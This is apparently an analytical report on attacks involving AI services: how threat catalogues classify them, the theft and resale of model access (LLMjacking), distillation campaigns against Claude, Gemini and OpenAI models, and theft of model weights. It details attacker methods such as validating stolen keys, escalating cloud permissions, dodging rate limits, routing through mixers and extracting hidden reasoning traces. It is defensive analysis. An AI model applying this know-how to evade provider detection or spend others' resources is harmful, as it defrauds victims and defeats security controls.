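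Even AI Model Access covers more than break-ins. MITRE's definition includes reaching a model through a public interface or an ordinary product, so a criminal with a paid chatbot subscription may qualify. CrowdStrike's own examples are more hostile, but they differ in their aims. A honeypot recorded one attacker trying to extract configuration secrets from AI server software. Another exploited similar software at a customer to mine cryptocurrency, which requires the server's processors but not its model.

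CrowdStrike defines Cost Harvesting as deliberately overloading a victim's AI services to cause financial harm, but also discusses LLMjacking under that heading. Business Standard treats the two as different, with Cost Harvesting going a step further than the theft of access. The distinction is reasonable, because someone who resells stolen access runs up the same bill but would much prefer the victim not to notice. In CrowdStrike's main example, the thief kept sending tiny requests to check that the service was still available, as one would expect of a reseller with customers. CrowdStrike's finding is decent evidence that attackers are spending victims' AI budgets, but much weaker evidence that they intend to cause financial damage.

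Changes in the catalogues can also distort comparisons over time. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but ATLAS still had Defense Evasion in release 2026.07. CrowdStrike counts in both catalogues, so readers can no longer directly compare its counts for this part of the catalogues.

### What the other catalogues are for

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST mainly defines types of attack. It classifies them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of a model's life at which the attacker interferes. Its evidence comes from the research literature, so it can include attacks that have only been shown to work in a laboratory. NIST revises it in editions, which is often enough to keep the concepts current but too slow to report attack campaigns as they happen.

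OWASP, a non-profit foundation, writes for people who build software. It is best known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks, one of which covers applications built on language models. A developer can work through a list before releasing a product. The order of the entries reflects the contributors' judgement of risk, not a count of attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues describe another OWASP publication, the *AI Security and Privacy Guide*, as an overview of attack types with recommended controls, and advise combining it with other sources.

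The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in AI systems and gives each an identifier, much as the standard CVE register does for ordinary software flaws. In its public part, Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. They take the recent reports as a sign that the project is still active, though not continuously. One of the two describes a model that judges the sentiment of a neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence names, a defect someone had pointed out in a tweet in March 2022. No attacker was involved, but AVID includes such defects because it covers ethics and performance as well as security.

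The AI Incident Database is far larger and busier. By March 2026 it held 1,366 distinct incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. Each incident must involve an alleged harm or near-harm connected with an AI system. That definition includes accidents, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, but the database will probably miss attacks whose harm nobody notices, such as someone copying a model through its interface.

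These resources would treat an ordinary case of LLMjacking differently. ATLAS would list it as the use of valid accounts followed by Cost Harvesting. The AI Incident Database could list it, with the company that paid the bill as the harmed party. AVID would probably have no entry, since the model worked as designed, and password theft fits awkwardly into a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Finding no such thefts in AVID or the taxonomy would not show that they are rare.

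### Researchers' attacks and criminals' attacks

After the OpenClaw investigation, one could object that ATLAS as a whole records what researchers submit more than what attackers do. The entries on agents support this objection fairly well. Zenity helped MITRE develop the 15 techniques and sub-techniques added in version 5.0.0. Zenity says that its expertise comes from its own research into how people can misconfigure, manipulate and exploit agents, and that this research also went into an attack matrix it maintains. A later addition, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages that lure an agent into clicking or copying something harmful. Zenity illustrates it with a hypothetical purchasing assistant.

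Researchers can carry out many of these attacks, but Zenity sells protection against them, so the length of the list is a poor measure of danger. ATT&CK's October 2026 release described 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns, while ATLAS has only a few dozen case studies, some of which are exercises.

MITRE's defenders can reply that the person who submits a case may not be the person who carried out the attack. Zenity also contributed the case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft's incident responders had found in a victim's network. SesameOp received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, so it blended in with legitimate AI traffic. It used an AI service rather than attacking one, so it only partly supports the relevance of ATLAS to attacks on AI. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 organisations that contributed to the latest phase of work, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and several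 banks, and some of these see real intrusions every day.

If a catalogue listed only confirmed attacks, defenders would also learn of each technique only after someone had fallen victim to it. Attackers can read the same research as defenders, and ATLAS lists searching published work on AI vulnerabilities as a technique. The maturity label is meant to make early inclusion safe, because users can now filter the matrix by maturity and exclude techniques that only researchers have demonstrated. I think this works for people who use the filter, but it doesn't help those who quote the total number of techniques.

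CrowdStrike's observations provide a rough test of whether catalogued techniques match what attackers do, since they come from hostile activity rather than submissions. Many of the most common techniques on its ATLAS chart are ordinary, such as valid accounts, phishing and malicious packages. But the chart also includes Modify AI Agent Configuration. MITRE had rated this technique only as Demonstrated in its OpenClaw table in February, so the researchers seem to have described a technique that attackers really use.

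Prompt injection is missing from the chart, although it is among the most frequent techniques in the OpenClaw cases. Its absence is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using it, because CrowdStrike's hunters work largely from records of processes, files, network connections and cloud accounts, which seldom reveal an injection. Attackers may still seldom use it when a stolen password is enough, but better evidence would have to come from operators who record both the text their agents read and what the agents did next.

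## Stolen access to models and its resale

Someone with a stolen key can use a model without tricking it, and the provider bills the key's owner. Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. An early case, described in Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation*, had most of the features of later ones. The attackers broke into a web application through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, copied cloud credentials from it and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models. They ran a reverse proxy, a program that passes on other people's requests, so that users could share several stolen accounts without seeing the credentials.

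At first the thieves used models that the victim had already activated. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that later in 2024 Sysdig found them activating models themselves, and that on 11 July it recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The thieves' ability to activate models mattered more than the number of requests, because it meant any company with a cloud account could be a victim, even one that had never used a language model.

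### Obtaining a key or an identity

The fullest account of the present trade is a post by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, published on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had by then responded to cases in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Besides the daily charges of more than $100,000, Mandiant found totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. These figures are the worst cases, and Google didn't say what a typical victim lost. Jamie Collier, an adviser in the threat intelligence group, says in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* that the group saw only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now sees an ecosystem.

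Some thieves collect model keys from public code, but the most common way in was a stolen cloud identity. This can expose more of the victim's systems, because a model key usually opens one service, whereas a cloud identity may also open databases and storage and may have permission to create further keys. Thieves who hold an employee's cloud credentials can get around multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) by using a program to generate new access keys, as The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) explains.

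Attackers also steal keys with malware. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer, now also search developers' machines for the settings files of AI tools. These files often hold paid keys in plain text.

A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 gained access in two ways. It entered one company's cloud through a misconfigured key for a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. It also ran a fake portal that invited people to join a group of language-model users. The portal sent visitors to the real model service to log in, then asked them to copy a block of data from that site and paste it into the portal. The block contained an active session token, which a website issues after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each action.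 With the token, UNC6993 could use the account without the password or the second proof of identity.

Thieves can also get in without credentials if a company leaves a model server open to the internet. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* describes scripts that look for exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines, and install the thieves' models on them. The victim loses computing power and electricity, and no provider sends a bill that might reveal the theft.

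### Testing it and widening its permissions

A stolen credential may be expired, limited or already revoked, so thieves test it before they sell it. The tiny requests that Google saw were for a single-token reply, which proves that the key works and costs almost nothing. Wiz describes a script that checks with the cloud provider which AI services a credential may use, without querying a model, so an alert based only on model use would miss it.

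In a May 2026 case from CrowdStrike, a criminal with a long-term access key checked the account and its permissions and found the AI models blocked. Business Standard reports that the criminal then obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions, and completed the steps required for model access in the cloud provider's web console. The criminal then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, until the service began to throttle them. CrowdStrike did not give the final bill, and it can't be calculated from the number of requests because many were probably small and the service may have rejected some.

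Google's cases are similar but more varied. UNC6993 tried to create more keys and switch on related services, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another thief signed victims' accounts up to pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models. This thief repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, and checked the victim's billing page to track the charges, TechRadar reports. Others set up accounts for later use, including one disguised as an internal tool for optimising bills. One attacker used a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary keys into administrator keys.

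Intruders with this much access rarely use only the models. In one intrusion, the attacker searched a data warehouse for administrator passwords and sensitive columns and carried out storage operations associated with data theft, according to Help Net Security. In a case that @IT describes, the attacker entered through a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed, switched on Google's enterprise AI service and built a private AI system inside the victim's cloud that retrieved and used the victim's documents. The attacker also requested a larger allowance of graphics processors, the chips that run models, and kept several large machines running at the victim's expense. A company that treats such an incident as a billing dispute may recover the money without learning that the attacker read its files.

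### The resale business

The people who steal access often don't sell it themselves. Google found one set of criminals obtaining access and another running what it calls LLM Mixers, gateways that pool stolen keys, meter each customer's use and hide where requests come from. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* explains that a customer sends a question to the mixer, which forwards it to the model with one of the stolen keys and returns the answer. The customer pays the mixer, while the provider sees only the victim's key and bills the victim.

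Pooling also protects the seller against interruptions. If one victim revokes a key, the mixer can send the next request through another key, and customers may not notice. Red Canary reports the same use of several accounts behind a reverse proxy. Some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account they sold, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article.

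Mixers can also disguise their traffic at the victim's end. One attacker registered a domain name that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to route the company's model access to a resale service called newapi.pro. An employee reading the network records could easily have mistaken the connection for an internal one.

The best-documented seller outside Google's cases is silver.inc. Researchers at Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, linked it to a chain in which one set of machines scans the internet for exposed AI servers, a second tests them and a marketplace sells the access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* says the marketplace offered more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency.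 Honeypots recorded the 35,000 attack sessions behind the headline in December 2025 and January 2026, but by the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to tools and data.

Prices elsewhere vary widely. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, which would bring a $200 monthly subscription down to $6. The average price of AI accounts on the forums that Google watches still more than doubled during 2026, which is compatible with extreme discounts on some accounts. There were many more buyers and sellers, so the rising price suggests that demand grew faster than supply. The rise could also reflect a change in the kinds of accounts on sale. Collier says that nobody on these forums pays much for a private person's AI account but that a company's account does fetch money, so the average would rise if sellers offered a larger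 share of company accounts.

### What the Jet Night figures imply

Jet Night is a mixer that sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. Google says a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One criminal who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

Dividing the charges by the number of calls gives about $2 a call, which is a lot for one question and answer. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $2 buys 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Programming agents can use that many because they may send a large body of code and the whole task history with each request. A good part of the traffic therefore probably came from agents rather than people chatting.

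At $2 a call, a $60 monthly subscription covers 30 calls, or one a day. Jet Night would have needed the monthly fees of more than 16,000 subscribers to pay the legitimate price for those eight hours. Google concludes that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys, because it charges so much less than the legitimate price.

I think that conclusion is probably right, but the price gap is the weaker part of the evidence for it. At $2 a call, even a legitimate $250 plan would cover only 125 calls a month. Sellers of flat-rate plans can stay in business because most subscribers use far less than the heaviest ones, and Jet Night's subscribers may be no different. If its average subscriber makes 200 calls a month at 10 cents each, the access would cost $20 at full price, and Jet Night would have $40 left without stealing anything. The eight hours may also have been far from typical.

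Google's direct observations are better evidence. The service did use stolen keys, and Jet Night announced several outages on Telegram, which Google attributes to victims discovering break-ins and revoking their keys. A business that bought its access would be unlikely to lose it so often. Google's evidence doesn't rule out other cheap sources of access alongside the keys, such as fraudulently registered accounts.

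The $1 million is the victim's cost and is a poor guide to the criminals' income. If Jet Night had 2,000 subscribers, its revenue would be $120,000 a month, about an eighth of what this one victim lost in a working day. Google didn't publish the number of subscribers, the number of companies whose keys the service used, or what the intruders received for them. It is also unclear whether the victim paid the whole sum and whether subscribers got the advanced models that were advertised.

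The seller's incentives help explain the size of the loss. The mixer pays the same for a stolen key whether it carries $1,000 of traffic or $1 million, so the mixer has no reason to limit its use. The key may also stop working at any moment, which gives the mixer some reason to use it quickly. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Losses from cryptojacking build more slowly because a hijacked machine can do only so much work in an hour.

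### Pools of fraudulently registered accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that some attackers get cheap model access without hacking a company. They register large numbers of accounts, exploit free trials, and replace each account when the provider bans it. UNC6201, a group that Google links to China, tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script is supposed to automate the whole procedure, including CAPTCHAs and text-message confirmation codes. Another China-linked group, UNC5673, used relay software that pools accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and splits their cost among several users.

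A pool of trial accounts uses relay software similar to a mixer's, but it takes free usage from the provider and leaves no other company with an unexpected bill. Detection therefore falls to the provider, which can look for batches of accounts that sign up in the same way or connect through the same relay. Attackers respond with browsers that give each account a separate apparent identity. These pools don't appear in the records of a company checking for misuse of its own keys, and a count of "illicit model access" that includes them would overstate how many companies thieves have stolen from. A large pool is also useful for model extraction, which requires a great many queries.

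### Which traces come early enough

Each step leaves something that a defender could find, and almost all of it has an innocent explanation.

| Step | Trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the credential | Often none in the victim's own logs; a scan of public code may find the key | The key is old and no longer works |
| Testing | One-token requests, questions about permissions, refused calls | A developer is checking a connection |
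| Widening of permissions | New keys and service accounts, an AI service switched on, a request for a larger allowance | A team is starting an AI project |
| Resale | Many models, regions and sizes of request through one account; regular checks that the service is up | The company has given all its staff an assistant |
| Billing | A budget alert, then an invoice | The project is popular |

The faster an attacker spends, the sooner an alert has to reach somebody. The Jet Night victim lost about $125,000 an hour, so an hour's delay in an alert would have cost that much, and a monthly invoice would have arrived after the whole loss. TechRadar's claim that costs can reach six figures in six minutes goes beyond the cases Google described. At the Jet Night rate, reaching $100,000 would take about 48 minutes.

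The most useful trace is probably an AI service that somebody has switched on without authorisation. In several of Mandiant's cases the services were off when the intruders arrived, so this trace appeared before any charge for using a model. Google advises companies to treat it as a serious security incident. An alert for it will hardly ever be false in a company that doesn't use these services, but will be false most of the time in one whose developers start new AI projects every week. Companies of the second kind are also likely to have the large allowances that resellers want. CrowdStrike's victim had an equally good chance to notice the attack, since the refused calls, temporary credentials and raised permissions all came before the burst.

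Single-token tests come early too, but on their own they look like a developer's connection check.

Once resale begins, the theft is hard to detect because every request carries a valid credential and looks like normal use. Companies also expect their use of AI to rise. Hultquist told the Financial Times that this is the best time for hackers to slip into company accounts unnoticed, because businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use. For example, if a company spent $20,000 on models last month, expects to spend $24,000 this month and has set an alert at $30,000, a thief can use up to $6,000 worth of access without triggering it. If the company then treats the new total as normal, the thief can take more the next month.

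In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig says that a thief who uses little may never be noticed, while one who uses two billion tokens a day will show up as a spike. A mixer that spread $1 million of traffic over 200 companies and 30 days could exploit this, because each company would lose only about $167 a day. No published case shows a mixer doing this, but such thefts are also the least likely to be published.

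The variety of requests may therefore be a better sign of stolen access than their number. A company's own application tends to send similar requests to one or two models from a few places. The traffic in CrowdStrike's case varied in size and went to several models in several regions, as expected when many unrelated customers share an account. A company can check for this variety without reading prompts, but a general assistant for staff will also produce some of it.

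Alerts still depend on someone reading them in time, and thieves can work at night. A hard limit on spending or requests works without anyone watching, and in CrowdStrike's case throttling ended the burst. The limit needs to cover the whole project or company, because the thief who kept replacing service accounts was evading limits that applied to each account separately. It also needs to be out of reach of the identities that use the models, or an intruder can request a higher one, as the attacker in Mandiant's case did for graphics processors. A limit low enough to stop a thief quickly may also cut off paying customers during a busy hour, so companies with successful AI products will be tempted to set it high.

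Revoking the stolen key is often not enough to stop the misuse. By the time the charges appear, the intruder may have created more keys and disguised accounts, and can use them to resume spending within minutes. The company also has to find everything created with the stolen identity, which is possible only if it kept records from before the charges rose.

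## Copying models through queries and stealing them by intrusion

Model extraction often relies on the same kind of account pools as the trade in cheap access. The attacker never accesses the original model's weights and may pay for every query, so there may be no stolen key to revoke and no unexpected bill.

### How the copying works

To copy a model through queries, an attacker first chooses the queries, for example 100,000 programming tasks, and sends them to the target model. The attacker stores the answers and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. The attacker then tests how closely the student's answers match the target's on queries left out of the training.

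Call the queries x₁ to xₙ and the target's answers y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to make an average penalty, L, as small as possible:

L = (1/n) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ), where ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the target's answer to the same query. With natural logarithms, the loss on a query is about 0.7 when this probability is 50% and about 4.6 when it is 1%, so training teaches the student to reproduce whatever the target wrote, mistakes included. For short answers, agreement is the share of held-back queries on which the two models match. Two good essays or programs rarely match word for word, so for long answers a copier would more likely compare the models' scores on a test.

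The target's provider sees the queries and the answers it sent back. It doesn't see how the copier chose the queries, or the training, which happens on someone else's computers. It may not see the agreement test either, because the copier can run it on answers set aside from the earlier queries.

Copiers often want a model's reasoning trace as well as its final answers. The trace is the written working that many current models produce before they reply, and providers usually hide or summarise it. It is better training material than an answer alone because it gives the student model intermediate steps to imitate. A copier can also have the target model grade answers against a rubric, then use the scores to reward its own model during training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in this way.

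### Google's two figures

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts included a harmless-sounding instruction to think in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning traces.

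By September Google was reporting far larger campaigns. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that coordinated campaigns now hit Google's models regularly and that some exceed 100 million prompts, across text, images, audio and video. The operators used proxies, fraudulent accounts and compromised credentials to hide.

The second figure is a thousand times the first, but two figures aren't enough to show a trend. Google chose the February case to illustrate one method, while the September figure describes only the larger campaigns. If Google had also faced a campaign of 100 million prompts in 2025 and left it out of the February report, the published figures would be the same. Measuring a trend would require monthly totals counted in the same way, and an estimate of how much Google's detection had improved over the period.

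### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic has published much more detail. In February it accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic made accusations against operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's September threat report named seven laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for several of them.

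| Disclosed | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot AI | – | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | – | over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
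| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

The two Alibaba rows overlap by five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, the overlapping weeks account for some 23 million of the later total, which leaves about 128 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled around the time Anthropic complained to the senators, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

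Some of this traffic may have served purposes other than extraction. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure and to research model architecture. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a training script gets ordinary programming help, even though the request may break Anthropic's access rules.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's main method was similar to the one used in the Gemini case. Every request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its own model, Qwen.

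Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek used characteristic strings of text to identify requests from certain programming tools, then forwarded them to Claude's Opus model. Customers' requests are good queries for a copier because they are varied and realistic, and the copier doesn't have to write them. The forwarding also affected ordinary users, whom Google says extraction doesn't usually endanger, by sending their questions to a company they hadn't chosen.

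OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo of 12 February 2026 to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories with new methods designed to evade OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that, according to OpenAI, Chinese developers who used to just collect reasoning traces now also generate artificial training data, clean it on a large scale and then train the student model on preferences between answers.

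OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to extract hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, entering a database or reaching stored conversations. Anthropic says Moonshot also bypassed the protection on Claude's reasoning traces, by replaying material from one session in another. The methods and dates are similar enough to suggest that copiers were testing several providers' defences that summer, but they don't show that the same people were responsible.

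### Attribution and the replies

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

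That last observation is good evidence that someone wanted Claude's newest abilities, since a business that uses a model to sort invoices has little reason to switch overnight. The links to named employees would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't let outsiders inspect them. The totals are probably less certain than the names. Laboratories often reach Claude through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with other customers' requests. Anthropic had to decide which requests belonged to the laboratory.

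The US government has endorsed the accusations. In a memo of 23 April, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale extraction, according to WYSU (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, dated the campaigns to at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Five of these six companies are also on Anthropic's list of seven. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they may also have relied on the providers' reports, in which case the overlap would be weaker corroboration.

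The advisory's figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. eSecurity Planet reports that the six companies together obtained "billions of tokens" from four families of American models. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they alone would total 151 billion tokens. The agencies were either using "billions" loosely or counting much less of the traffic.

The Chinese responses mostly concern American motives. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time, but the article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry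 uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder. Three months later Anthropic put SenseTime on its own list. Tian is right that distillation is common, and the US agencies agree, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

### How providers detect coordinated accounts

A limit on each account's volume would catch some of these campaigns and miss others completely. At Alibaba's peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, the average account made more than 800. Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged between five and six per account per day, fewer than many office workers send in a morning.

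Providers therefore look for groups of accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts sending synchronised traffic in identical patterns and sharing payment methods. An investigator can link accounts that share a card, a network or an unusual form of prompt, and examine their requests as if they came from one customer. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of linked accounts, all testing the same narrow ability, are much harder to explain as innocent use.

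Linking accounts also reduces false alarms. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, that 1,000 of them belong to copiers, and that a detector catches 90% of the copiers' accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 copiers' accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so banning every flagged account would mostly affect innocent customers. The provider could probably rule out most of the innocent accounts by checking which flagged accounts share a payment card or prompt.

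Some legitimate customers' prompts look like a copier's even when viewed as a group. An insurer that summarises 200,000 claims sends huge numbers of nearly identical prompts. A company that evaluates models sends difficult questions on many subjects, asks for the reasoning and may have one model grade another's answers. If it has 5,000 questions and runs each 20 times, it sends 100,000 prompts, as many as the Gemini campaign and two-thirds of DeepSeek's February total.

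Even the use of fraudulent accounts doesn't prove that someone is trying to copy a model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory that only wanted to compare Claude with its own model would also have to disguise itself. Resellers' accounts can also look like extraction. In its September report, Anthropic describes an account that it traced to proxies shared with a banned account farm. The account had a randomly generated email address and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. It wasn't being used for extraction, but belonged to a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them was drafting a grant application on poxviruses, which also deserved an investigation.

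The content of the requests is therefore the best evidence of extraction. An insurer, for example, wants answers about its claims and has little use for Claude's hidden reasoning. If coordinated accounts repeatedly try to elicit that reasoning on subjects with no common business purpose, their requests are hard to explain as anything except the collection of training data. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's forwarding of prompts weakens this test, because those prompts came from people with real tasks.

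Providers can also make copying less effective without identifying the copier. They can summarise reasoning traces, and Google says it has real-time defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. Anthropic is developing safeguards for the same purpose and wants to leave the service unchanged for legitimate customers. Hindering copying conflicts to some extent with serving those customers, because detailed reasoning also helps them check a model's work.

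### Attack, breach of terms or competition

Google calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage", and Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it theft of intellectual property. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation, much as Kiribuchi and colleagues do. The dispute is therefore about permission and how the copier got the answers.

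According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argues that using fraudulent accounts to copy its model breaks its terms of service and undermines American export controls, which are meant to limit China's access to advanced AI. A breach of terms is a narrower accusation than theft, because the copier has broken an agreement but the provider still has its model. Providers write their own terms and can use them to forbid customers to train competing models.

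Critics also point out that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Music publishers are also suing it over song lyrics and are seeking more than $3 billion in one of their claims. Anthropic argues in the music cases that its use of the lyrics was fair.

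The comparison doesn't excuse anyone who created false accounts, but it is a serious problem for the broader claim that learning from someone's work without permission is theft. If Anthropic may train on lyrics against the publishers' wishes, it needs another reason why DeepSeek may not train on Claude's answers. The best available reason is how the copier got access. The authors likewise objected that Anthropic had allegedly downloaded their books from pirate libraries instead of buying copies. On that view, a developer who openly buys access and trains on ordinary answers has at most broken a contract. Security teams reasonably treat the use of stolen credentials, false identities or tricks to expose hidden reasoning as an attack, whatever the copier does with the answers.

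The disclosures also served a political purpose. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories and close loopholes in the chip rules. In February it had argued that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that their success therefore doesn't show that export controls have failed. According to CyberScoop, the agencies went further and called extraction the core of the companies' development strategy. Just Security also considers it clear that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

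The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much the student models learned from Claude, because it only counts the answers Claude gave. A direct test would be to train the same student model with and without those answers and compare the results. The accused companies could run this test, but outsiders don't have their training data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have mattered, since a modest amount of good data can help a great deal late in training, but they could equally have been one minor source among many.

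### Theft by intrusion

An intruder who copies the weights gets the original model and can run it without querying the provider. Defenders have to look for unusual access to model files and large transfers out of the network.

Mitchell describes one such case, which Mandiant investigated at a healthcare organisation. The attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to publish both unless the victim paid. At a company that makes AI tools for generating media, intruders took source code, prompts, model scripts, secrets and "skills" (packaged instructions for agents), and used them to try to extort the company. Google reported similar thefts in the government and technology sectors.

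These victims lost different kinds of property. A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it can't take back stolen weights. A competitor who reads its prompts and scripts may learn how the product works without the model. An extortionist only needs material that is embarrassing or costly to lose, so a small specialised model works as well as a famous one.

Small models are also easier to copy out of a network. A model with 100 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes and can be transferred over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in 16 seconds. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte and needs about 22 hours on the same connection. That gives a defender time to notice, but size alone isn't much protection, since Anthropic's September report describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of other data from a technology provider.

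Spies steal AI research for different reasons and prefer that the victim never find out. Anthropic describes a group it links to Russian espionage that stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group spent several days taking the system apart and learned its architecture, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. It seemed particularly interested in firmware for AI vision. UNC6508, the espionage group that ran a local model inside hospitals it had broken into, could have used it to sort through stolen research, including AI research.

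The confirmed thefts of models by intruders involve specialised products, and no developer of a frontier model appears to have publicly confirmed that intruders took its weights. Google's February finding of no direct attacks by the state-backed groups it tracks offers some reassurance about Google's own models but much less about other developers' models. The finding also doesn't cover groups Google doesn't track or dishonest employees. Copying a model leaves the original working normally, so a developer that missed the transfer might learn of the theft only if the copy turned up elsewhere.

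## Compromised packages, add-ons and model files

Intruders can steal keys from many companies by corrupting something they all install, instead of breaking into each one. Criminals did this to the LiteLLM gateway in March 2026, and an attacker whom LiteLLM hasn't named did the same in October.

### How one package reaches many keys

A team that builds an AI service writes only part of the software itself. It also downloads packages for calling models, searching documents and running agents, and those packages install others that they depend on. The security company Integrity360 lists CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and OpenHands among the AI frameworks that install LiteLLM as a dependency, so a developer may have LiteLLM without choosing it.

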